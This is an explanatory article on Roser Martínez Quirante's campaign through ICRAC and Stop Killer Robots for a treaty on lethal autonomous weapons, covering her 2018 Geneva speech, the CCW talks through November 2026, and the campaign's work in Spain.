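# Roser Martínez Quirante's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons

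## Who Martínez Quirante is, and what the campaign wants

Roser Martínez Quirante teaches administrative law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) and campaigns for an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets, including people, without further human intervention. She belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, and through it she takes part in Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations. She has done much of her work on the subject with Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, a colleague in the UAB law faculty and fellow ICRAC member.

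According to her biographical note in Revista Idees, a Catalan journal, she has been a professor of administrative law since 2002 and has also taught at the UAB's School of Prevention and Integral Security since it opened in 2004. She came to the subject of weapons through administrative law, which deals with what public authorities may permit, restrict and forbid. She taught security law and the regulation of firearms in the United States and Europe, and coordinated a security research group with the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

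Her research then moved to autonomous weapons. She and Rodríguez Álvarez published a Spanish book on them in 2018 and an English edition, *Towards a New AI Race*, in 2019. Her earlier interest is still visible in the English edition. One of its last headings concerns lethal microdrones "in the hands of citizens", which is a question about private weapons as much as about armies.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

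A crew on the ground operates the Reaper, an armed American drone. The crew watches the camera feed, judges that a certain truck is a target, and fires. Suppose a commander sends up a drone with instructions to search a valley and strike whatever its sensors match to a stored profile of a military truck. The software, rather than a person, then selects the truck, perhaps an hour after launch, and the commander may learn which truck it was only after the strike.

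Campaigners want humans to keep control of two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. They do not object to a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself, as long as a person controls those two steps. The wording varies slightly. In the speech that Martínez Quirante gave to states in 2018, ICRAC (2018) referred to the selection and "elimination" of targets. *Report on Activities*, by the coalition's then coordinator Wareham (2018), summarised the coalition's briefing for states that year, which listed three steps: identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them.

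Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not, so counts of autonomous weapons need care. In *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2022) cites a 2018 Red Cross count of about 130 systems and other counts of nearly 300. But he includes in these totals weapons such as the Reaper and the Patriot anti-missile system, which he calls semi-autonomous because a person supervises the choice of target. Fewer weapons meet the strict definition. The Stop Killer Robots coalition maintains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. The Associated Press was more cautious in November 2026, writing that activists report some cases of armed drones striking targets independently, but no widespread rollout.

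Campaigners propose a standard of "meaningful human control", under which a person must judge each use of force and be able to stop it. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be present and still control very little. Rodríguez Álvarez gives the example of the Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system classed a British fighter as a legitimate target, the operators relied on it, and two airmen died. A Patriot also shot down an American aircraft and killed its pilot. People were in the loop both times, but in his view they trusted the machine too much to act as a check on it.

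How much a person must know, and how much time they must have, is still in dispute. Almost every state that spoke at the UN talks in April 2018 wanted to retain human control, Wareham recorded, but they could not agree whether to call it "meaningful", "appropriate", "necessary" or "significant". Wareham argued that states should resolve such differences while negotiating a treaty rather than beforehand. In August 2019 two ICRAC members, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, wrote a paper on what makes human control "meaningful", which ICRAC distributed at the talks. Agreeing that humans should stay in control commits a state to rather little until someone writes down what control requires.

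### ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots

The movement began with a few academics who followed military robotics. In 2007 the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey warned in *The Guardian* that robot wars had become a reality. In the same year Landmine Action, a British disarmament group, came out in favour of a treaty against machines that choose their own targets. Sharkey founded ICRAC in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. (ICRAC is a different body from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ICRC, whose representatives attend the same meetings.)

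ICRAC's first public statement, reproduced by Rodríguez Álvarez, already contained the core of the later campaign: a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because machines should not make the decision to kill people. The founders also wanted to discuss limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled systems, and bans on nuclear weapons on unmanned systems and on robotic weapons in space. The coalition that followed took up only the ban on armed autonomous systems.

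That coalition began at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, where seven non-governmental organisations agreed to form a campaign. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the case against such weapons in a report, *Losing Humanity*. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. ICRAC was a co-founder. Several of the other organisations had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, so they added experience of lobbying for weapons treaties to the academics' technical knowledge.

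Stop Killer Robots originally sought a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its aims are now broader but less absolute. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes the mission as a new treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. The coalition wants states to prohibit systems that target people, and it demands meaningful human control in any use of force, in policing and border control as well as in war. It has also extended its work to AI-enabled targeting and to decision-support systems, which advise a human on whom or what to attack. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, writes that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons nevertheless remains the primary objective.

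ICRAC's own position is similar. Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026) lists ICRAC's minimum demands: duties that ensure meaningful human judgement, a prohibition on systems that cannot guarantee adequate human control, and requirements of transparency, oversight and accountability. Such a treaty would keep some weapons with autonomous functions legal, subject to conditions. The campaigners' call to "ban killer robots" is therefore not now a demand to remove all autonomy from weapons.

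At the end of 2025 the Stop Killer Robots coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than a year earlier. In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez put it at over 180 organisations in 66 countries. Its steering committee has nine member organisations, including ICRAC, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Since 2025 the coalition has run its own affairs as a Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva. Before that, Mines Action Canada, one of its members, managed its money and staff. The coalition lists Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez in its annual report as campaigners in Spain. The programme in ICRAC's *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots* (2019) shows that both had a part in the public launch in Madrid in March 2019.

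### How the UN convention works

The campaigners have taken their demand mainly to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The convention's detailed rules are in five attached protocols (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), one of which bans blinding laser weapons. If the states of the CCW agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, those rules would form a new protocol, which would bind the states that consented to it.

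At the end of 2013 the states agreed to take up lethal autonomous weapons, and they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues*. Despite its name, the group is open to any interested state. It discusses the subject and agrees on a report. The states then decide the group's mandate, meaning what it may do next, at their annual meeting or at a review conference held every five years.

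Much of the diplomatic struggle is over the verbs in the mandate. For 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. So the experts could draft provisions while leaving open whether these would become law. The draft is known as the "rolling text" because the chair revises it from session to session. To turn it into a protocol, states would have to agree to negotiate one and then agree on the outcome.

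Each of these decisions requires consensus, so a large majority counts for much less than it would in a vote. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention, and any one of them can stop an agreement. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Some of the 130 must be outside the convention, since it has only 128 parties. Despite this support, the review conference of November 2026 gave the talks two more years to "elaborate" an instrument instead of opening treaty negotiations.

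Organisations like ICRAC attend as observers. They may speak, but they have no part in the consensus, so they cannot approve or block a text. Wareham reported that the CCW accepted working papers from states and the Red Cross committee for the April 2018 session but takes none from non-governmental organisations, although its website did link to the coalition's briefing note. Campaigners therefore do much of their work outside the formal debate. In the week of the April session, they met delegates from more than 50 countries and held two side events.

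Even the right to observe depends on states' goodwill. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the November 2026 conference in a dispute over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

### Her status in Geneva

Martínez Quirante first appears in the coalition's GGE delegation lists in April 2018. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation & Twitter Handles* (2017) lists six ICRAC delegates for the November 2017 session, and she is not among them. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018), drawn up on 4 April for the next session, lists seven, including her and Rodríguez Álvarez. So she was attending for ICRAC by the spring of 2018. A notice on ICRAC's website from April 2019 describes her as a member, but the exact date she joined is unknown, since she could have been a member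 before she travelled to Geneva.

Spanish and Portuguese media have called Martínez Quirante a UN "delegate". *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, a book chapter she wrote with Rodríguez Álvarez, describes them both as "delegados" at the UN convention. The word is not false, since any organisation that attends may send a delegation, and the coalition uses that term for its own. But newspaper readers will probably take "UN delegate" to mean someone who represents a government or works for the United Nations, and she did neither.

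The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019), which covers the GGE's March and August sessions that year, lists her under non-governmental organisations, in the coalition's delegation, with ICRAC as her affiliation and a mistaken "Mr." before her name. It lists a lecturer from the Universidad Pablo de Olavide in Seville under a separate heading for universities and other bodies. Martínez Quirante is not in that group, so she was registered as a campaigner and not as a representative of the UAB. Their university described Rodríguez Álvarez, who attended the March 2026 session through ICRAC, as an "accredited academic observer", and "observer" would be the better word for Martínez Quirante as well.

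She gave her 2018 speech at the annual meeting of the states parties that November, not at a GGE session. The evidence for it is the published text, which ICRAC headed as its own statement, "as delivered by" her in Spanish. The demands in it are therefore ICRAC's, and the heading doesn't show how much of the wording was hers.

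## The 2018 speech to states in Geneva, and the talks since

When Martínez Quirante addressed the annual CCW meeting in November 2018, she began with what she saw as a consensus among states that humans should keep control over autonomous weapons, especially their critical functions. She said ICRAC was satisfied with that consensus and so believed the time had come for binding legal rules. She gave three reasons for such rules, concerning law, ethics and security.

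The English version of the speech that ICRAC published beside the Spanish reads like a rough translation, so the Spanish is the better guide. In the English, Martínez Quirante asks states to consider how limited current technology is at selecting "objectives", but in Spanish she said "objetivos legítimos", legitimate targets. Her legal argument depends on that difference, because a weapon can find a target that is not lawful.

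### Whether the weapons could obey the law

She first argued that autonomous weapons cannot guarantee compliance with international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians (distinction) and not to attack where they expect excessive harm to civilians (proportionality). She told states not to give future technology a "blank check". Companies were already selling AI on a large scale, and its decision and face-recognition algorithms had shown biases that could be disastrous in war. She added that states investing based on speculation would find it practically impossible to go back.

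The evidence is thin for such a general conclusion. Biased face recognition shows that this kind of software can fail, but not that every autonomous weapon must fail. "Guarantee" is also a very high standard, since no army can guarantee that its soldiers will obey the law. It seems more reasonable to ask whether a weapon would comply with the law at least as well as the people it replaces, and whether anyone could show this before using it.

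Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported that Russia and the United States reject new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, a Russian delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing case for adding preventive restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also said that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

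This reply has some force. If a weapon cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, the law already forbids an army to send it into a village, so the weapon's failings are not in themselves a reason for a new treaty. But a treaty could add a common answer to questions the old rules leave open, such as how predictable a weapon must be and how long it may search without supervision. Austria argued at the same meeting that states need legal clarity because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, that existing law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers".

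The Red Cross committee's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also has better examples than biased face recognition, such as a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon could identify the bus correctly and still strike it unlawfully because its status had changed. A tank is a military target at all times, so the risk of such a mistake is much lower. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, although his uniform is the same.

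Defenders of the technology answer that machines could spare civilians, and the Russian delegate claimed that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm. There is some reason to believe this, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, and if it is true, a ban would lead to more deaths. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises, but it doesn't show whether autonomous weapons would do more or less harm than weapons controlled by people. Some of the destruction may come from commanders' choice of targets, however accurate their weapons are.

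ICRAC's *Statements* (2025) gives a more direct answer. Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, argues there that even if the weapons are very precise, precision does not begin to address proportionality. To judge proportionality, someone must weigh a military objective against the lives an attack may take, and Asaro holds that any numbers a programmer assigns to these are arbitrary at best.

### Dignity, and who makes the decision

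Martínez Quirante's second claim was that a machine cannot recognise a human being as such, or respect one as a holder of rights and dignity. She argued that it registers only "a bit of information", has no ethics or intuition, and cannot understand what a war is or what it means to end a life.

She used "recognise" in a moral sense, to mean seeing a person as someone whose death needs a justification, not just detecting them in a video as software can. She argued that humans must therefore make every decision to kill, and must not make it arbitrarily.

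Martínez Quirante said that although people develop the software, this does not turn its calculated results into human decisions. For example, a programmer might write a rule to attack anyone who carries a long metal object near a certain road. If a man walks there with a ladder two years later, the weapon will fire. The programmer decided on the rule, but nobody considered this man. The experts in Geneva have since made a similar distinction. In the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator sets the target's parameters.

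The step is sound but limited. People often decide by general rule. When an officer orders soldiers to fire on anyone who crosses a line, for example, we say the officer has made a decision. Her distinction therefore shows only that nobody made a decision about the man with the ladder in particular. Whether that wrongs him depends on the claim about dignity.

A state could name a commander to answer for everything an autonomous weapon does, so that a court would always have someone to punish. Martínez Quirante said that this kind of responsibility is necessary but not sufficient. Someone must also recognise the human being, reflect on the value of life, and ask whether violence is justified, and a commander can accept responsibility for a death in advance without doing any of these things.

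If she is right, a treaty on accountability alone would miss the main moral problem. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 has a whole section on accountability, which states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It has less on moral reflection. An earlier draft, which Asaro quoted with approval in May 2025, called for a human to assess both legal obligations and ethical considerations. The December text still required a human to assess the legal obligations, but required only "due regard" for ethical considerations.

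Ordinary weapons are a problem for the argument from dignity. An artillery shell does not recognise anyone either, and gunners often kill people they never see. A defender of the argument has to say that the gunners, or whoever gave them the target, recognised the people they killed, which is not always convincing. Asaro's version for ICRAC is narrower and easier to defend. He distinguishes attacking a tank, while accepting that its crew may die, from building a machine whose target profile is a human being. The designers of such a machine "pre-authorize" a moral judgement about people they know nothing about. Asaro would let regulated weapons select military vehicles and installations by themselves. On this reading, dignity supports a ban on weapons that target people, but not on all autonomous weapons.

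### Easier wars, and better machines

Her third and last claim, about security, was that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for using force and make conflict more likely. She said human checks meant to allow a second look before an attack might be easy to switch off, and opposing algorithms would interact unpredictably. If a few states adopted the weapons, others would have strong incentives to follow, and the weapons would eventually reach groups that answer to no legal framework.

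The speech contains no evidence that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for attacking. The claim is plausible, because an attack does less political damage to a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers. But the same is true of remotely piloted drones, which the proposed treaty would not cover. Her points about switches and interacting algorithms are more specific to autonomy.

Better technology would affect the three claims differently. If engineers built a weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than any infantry unit, and detected surrender, much of the worry about distinction would go, but Asaro's point about proportionality would remain. The objection from dignity would still hold, unless one believes that a machine could become a moral agent. Parts of the security argument would become stronger, since cheap and effective weapons are more tempting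 to use and copy. The problem of how rival systems interact would also remain, because armies are unlikely to test their secret systems against each other beforehand. The failings of current machines could therefore justify a moratorium but probably not a permanent ban, which needs the arguments from dignity and security.

### The demand for a preventive ban

Martínez Quirante ended her speech by asking states to lay the foundations for a treaty preventively banning autonomous weapons. She based this on the precautionary principle, which holds that the threat of grave and possibly irreversible harm justifies action before anyone has proved it.

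Martínez Quirante used the principle to put the burden of proof on those who want the weapons, whereas Russia, in finding no convincing arguments for new restrictions, puts it on those who want the restrictions. Her argument is weaker if the machines would in fact spare civilians, because a ban could then do harm too. Her earlier remark about going back is therefore important, because a state that bans a weapon can change its mind later, but a state whose rivals already have the weapon will find it very hard to give the weapon up.

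Precaution does not require a total ban, since strict conditions are also a precaution. Martínez Quirante's speech is not quite consistent about which she wanted. Near the beginning she called for binding rules that "restrict" the use of autonomous weapons, and only at the end did she call for a treaty to prohibit them.

The CCW protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting early because, as the ICRC points out, it prohibited those weapons before their use became widespread. The comparison is imperfect, since a blinding laser is a particular device and engineers can add autonomy to many weapons. The time for prevention may be running out. By June 2026 the ICRC considered autonomous weapons "already a reality". A year earlier Matthew Breay Bolton, another ICRAC member, thought armies had not yet widely deployed them, but he was already urging diplomats to consider how to help victims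 and clean up contaminated environments.

### What ICRAC asked for in March 2026

The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's account of the GGE session of 2 to 6 March 2026 lists Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez and Abdulkarim Baybah, a doctoral candidate, as the university's participants with ICRAC, but not Martínez Quirante. The account does not link her personally to the wording of ICRAC's demands.

Those minimum demands had narrowed from a ban on all autonomous weapons to a ban on those without adequate human control, with positive duties for the rest. The ICRC calls this a "two-tier" approach. A missile-defence system that fires by itself at incoming rockets could remain legal if its users kept enough control over where and when it operates.

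The demand changed less between 2018 and 2026 than it appears to. If "autonomous weapon" means a weapon outside human control, the bans demanded in those years cover much the same systems. But under the rolling text's definition, which includes every weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, a total ban would also cover defensive weapons that many armies rely on. The narrower demand has a weakness that Martínez Quirante identified in 2018. A state that can easily switch off its human checks can turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one, and inspectors would struggle to notice.

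Even this narrower ban was missing from the experts' draft, known as the rolling text. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch noted that the draft contained positive duties on human control but did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts that the United States delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. The dispute casts doubt on the consensus Martínez Quirante had cited at the start of her speech, or at least on how much states had agreed to when they spoke of keeping control. Support for negotiations was still growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42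 countries in September 2025, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Varella writes that over 70 countries held this position by the end of the March session, partly because a group of African states had joined.

### How the rolling text shrank

The version of the rolling text that the experts discussed in March dated from 18 December 2025. Its prohibitions mostly repeat existing law: states may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, for instance, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The more original part concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure it, states should, among other things:

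- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- restrict its use to military objects within a defined perimeter.

These measures partly address the legal concerns in the 2018 speech. However, they are worded as recommendations, using "should", and the text would not forbid a weapon designed to target people.

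The chair turned the text into a draft report in July. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it a strong basis for negotiations, but regretted that it still had no ban on targeting people. The draft also no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps.

Instead the text became weaker. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, and the group adopted its report the next day. According to the UN transcript, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed subjects the report left out, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Panama noted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance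 on human control, so the "due regard" for ethics seems to have been removed too.

The American delegate praised the report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that word order, "human" describes the judgment but not the control.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister presented the outcome as a deal among 128 countries. Under the consensus rule, though, adoption means only that no state objected. The full title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the same issue, ending with "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report from the talks did not fully reflect the progress made, but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

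### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether to start negotiations, as Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also reported that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

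The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, and so is not a neutral observer. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegations had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain, and that night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft on screen still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

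The resulting two-year mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The result is meagre compared with the 2018 speech, in which Martínez Quirante asked for the foundations of a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons. Eight years later, the states' mandate mentions neither a treaty nor a prohibition. The agreed elements in the September report could still serve as a starting point if Russia and the United States changed their minds.

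Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. One possible place is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a decision. The Assembly held open consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025 under its resolution 79/62, and Asaro and Bolton spoke there. Asaro particularly welcomed the session on ethics, because the GGE had not made ethics the main focus of a substantive discussion for many years.

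An Assembly resolution could start negotiations on a treaty, though it would not itself bind states. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had told Le Poidevin in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW talks failed to produce agreement. Such a treaty could contain the prohibitions that Russia refused, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. South Africa, which wanted negotiations within the CCW, and South Korea both warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.

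## Bringing the campaign to Madrid and Barcelona, and to Spain's institutions

Governments decide at home what positions their delegates will take in Geneva. Rodríguez Álvarez, who was the coalition's coordinator in Spain in 2022, wrote that the campaign had to make citizens aware of the danger and get states and the UN to act. Nearly all of Martínez Quirante's recorded work within Spain is public speaking and writing. In the available accounts, it was her allies who lobbied Spanish politicians and diplomats.

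### The launch in Madrid

The organisers scheduled the campaign's presentation for six in the evening on Monday 11 March 2019, at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid. According to ICRAC's programme, the book came first. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez were to present their *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018), which had come out the previous September. Half an hour later five organisations were to present the campaign itself:

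- ICRAC;
- the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona;
- FundiPau, a Catalan peace foundation;
- CEIPAZ, a centre for peace education and research;
- DEMOSPAZ, an institute for human rights and non-violence.

The evening ended with an open discussion on the challenges of artificial intelligence. The programme names Martínez Quirante only in connection with the book. She may also have spoken for ICRAC in the second part, but the programme lists no individual speakers for that part.

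The organisers asked all countries to support the coalition's ban and negotiate a treaty to establish it. They named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries that were giving machines more autonomy in combat, and warned of an arms race, much as Martínez Quirante had in Geneva four months earlier. The programme contains no request specifically to Spain.

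It does mention that states could achieve a ban through "national laws and other measures" as well as a treaty. A national law needs no consensus in Geneva, so Spain's parliament could forbid the country's forces to buy or use these weapons, and its companies to make them, even if Russia or the United States objected. Such a law would not restrict foreign armies, which is presumably why the campaigners put the treaty first. Still, an administrative lawyer is expert in this kind of rule, so it is a little surprising that neither the programme nor Rodríguez Álvarez's account of the campaign three years later mentions a Spanish bill.

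### An event with Jody Williams

On 8 April 2019, Rodríguez Álvarez announced on ICRAC's website a second event, to be held in Barcelona on 12 April. The guest was Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. She had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2011 article, before the coalition existed. Rodríguez Álvarez listed Martínez Quirante among the ICRAC members who would take part.

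There seems to be no published report of the event, but it probably took place, since Williams was in the city the day before. Òmnium Cultural's *The trial's outcome will have consequences here but also in Europe* (2019) describes her at a debate there on the Thursday, alongside speakers from Oxfam Intermón, FundiPau and Òmnium, a Catalan cultural association. She had come to Spain to follow the trial of Catalan independence leaders, after the Supreme Court refused to hear her as a witness, and the campaigners apparently made use of her visit.

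Williams also met the president of Catalonia, Quim Torra, probably on the same trip. In an undated press release from the Government of Catalonia, *President Torra thanks Jody Williams*, both discuss the trial and self-determination. Neither mentions autonomous weapons, so the meeting isn't evidence that the campaign lobbied the Catalan government.

### University lawyers and peace organisations

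Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* page lists six Spanish members: Centre Delàs, CEIPAZ, DEMOSPAZ, the peace research association AIPAZ, the Basque peace centre Gernika Gogoratuz, and a Basque engineers' organisation. FundiPau, which helped present the campaign in Madrid, is not listed. The UAB is not listed either, but its lawyers take part through ICRAC.

Rodríguez Álvarez credits the peace and disarmament groups, together with academics from several universities, with making the Spanish campaign possible. He says the campaign gave talks, seminars and university classes and produced a large amount of printed and digital material. It also contacted political parties, which he does not name, to get Spain to take a position in international forums.

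Tica Font, a founder of Centre Delàs, is an expert on defence budgets and the arms trade. In *Tica Font*, an undated Xarxanet interview, she says the centre campaigns in universities, especially in law and computer engineering faculties. It also holds occasional sessions with some members of the parliamentary defence committee, and tries to stay in touch with the Spanish ambassador who handles the issue, to show that people in Spain oppose lethal autonomous weapons.

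The two groups roughly divide the work. The UAB lawyers supply legal argument and go to Geneva with ICRAC, while Centre Delàs brings knowledge of the arms industry and access to politicians. But they overlap a good deal. Rodríguez Álvarez wrote a 2019 report on armed and autonomous drones for Centre Delàs with Font and two others, and Font makes legal arguments too. She says that a computer would have to tell a shepherd carrying an AK-47 from a Taliban fighter planning an attack, and that it cannot do so.

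Martínez Quirante worked with both sides of this network. Gernika Gogoratuz's *Presentation of the "Critical Analysis of European Security and Defence" campaign* (2020) announced that she, Rodríguez Álvarez and Font would present Stop Killer Robots to the law faculty of the University of the Basque Country on 14 May 2020. The organisers planned two one-hour sessions, open to the public online. Like the Madrid programme, this is an announcement and contains no information about the audience.

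Font spends so much effort on audiences of this kind because she thinks the Spanish public is largely unaware of the problem. Governments follow opinion polls, she argues, so they have no reason to oppose a weapon that does not trouble their voters. Rodríguez Álvarez, however, cites Ipsos surveys in several countries in which an overwhelming majority favoured a ban. Both may be right, because many people will tell a pollster they are against killer robots but never think about the issue when they vote.

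An undated University of Barcelona programme lists a round table on the CCW talks that did not include Martínez Quirante. The panel included the coordinator of Centre Delàs, a robotics researcher and a lieutenant colonel from the Defence Ministry's policy department. The University of Barcelona also had its own representative at the Geneva talks, so the UAB's law faculty was not the only one in Catalonia with a link to them.

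### Links with Latin America

The main Latin American partner is SEHLAC, a network of human security organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2022 it sat with ICRAC on the coalition's steering committee. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* (2020), a SEHLAC member hosted the coalition's second global meeting, which more than 80 campaigners from 35 countries attended. Williams, SEHLAC's coordinator María Pía Devoto, and Laura Nolan of ICRAC, a software engineer, spoke at the opening press conference. These links are between organisations, and no source shows Martínez Quirante herself working with SEHLAC.

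Such allies are important to Font because she hopes middle-sized countries that only buy the technology will bring about a treaty. She expects little from the countries that develop it. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many states joined although the nuclear powers and most Western countries stayed out.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2023) noted that the 28th Ibero-American Summit, a meeting of Latin American countries with Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a special communiqué stressing the urgent need to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomy in weapons. The same 22 countries made a joint submission to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. Spain therefore belongs to a group that has asked for binding rules, although it is more reserved in its own written statements.

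### Appeals to Spanish and Catalan institutions

The public record shows no appeal by Martínez Quirante to the Spanish government, Congress, the Catalan Parliament or the Generalitat on autonomous weapons. There is no known letter or petition from her, and no motion that mentions her. She may still have approached them, either by speaking at a hearing that is hard to trace or by meeting officials privately, as Font did.

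The coalition can use Stop Killer Robots' *Compromiso parlamentario*, a pledge in Spanish for members of any parliament, in such appeals. Signatories promise to support their governments in negotiating a law that rejects "the automation of killing" and guarantees meaningful human control. The published form is blank, so it does not show whether anyone in Madrid or Barcelona has signed.

The InterAgency Institute, a research organisation, also tried to reach Spanish members of parliament in 2023. *The Expansion of the Debate on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Rodriguez and Martins, 2023) describes its plan to bring them together with Portuguese parliamentarians to debate AI in defence. The institute wanted the two countries to clarify their positions and move closer to the campaign's, and hoped to extend the project to Latin America and Africa later. The paper does not mention Martínez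 Quirante.

### Spain's official position

Spain had a position on lethal autonomous weapons before the campaign's launch in Madrid, so the launch cannot have caused it. Rodriguez and Martins, drawing on a Human Rights Watch survey, report that in 2018 Spain declared that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop or acquire any. It supported opening negotiations and held that humanitarian law requires sufficient human control over all weapons, but it did not support a ban. Nothing on record connects Martínez Quirante with Spain's declarations since the launch.

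The position also makes a national law more worth considering. A government that does not want these weapons would give up little by banning them for its own forces, and a law would bind later governments that might think differently, whereas the next defence minister can drop a declaration of intent.

Spain's submission to the UN Secretary-General, dated 23 May 2024, is less than a page long. In the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), which collects states' replies, Spain endorses the guiding principles that the Geneva experts drew up in 2019 and favours a two-tier approach "based on prohibitions and regulations". The submission does not list what Spain would prohibit or say that the rules should be legally binding. The rest describes the Defence Ministry's AI strategy of July 2023, which requires military AI to comply with national and international law and allow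 clear human supervision, so that someone can be held responsible.

Countries use "two-tier" to mean different things. In the same UN collection, Egypt uses it for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons with regulation of other military AI. The United States uses it for its draft articles, which explain how existing humanitarian law forbids some weapons and limits the use of others. Spain's short text is compatible with either meaning, so it does not commit Spain to a new ban. It is also vaguer than what the campaign wants, because people can supervise a system in general without judging each attack.

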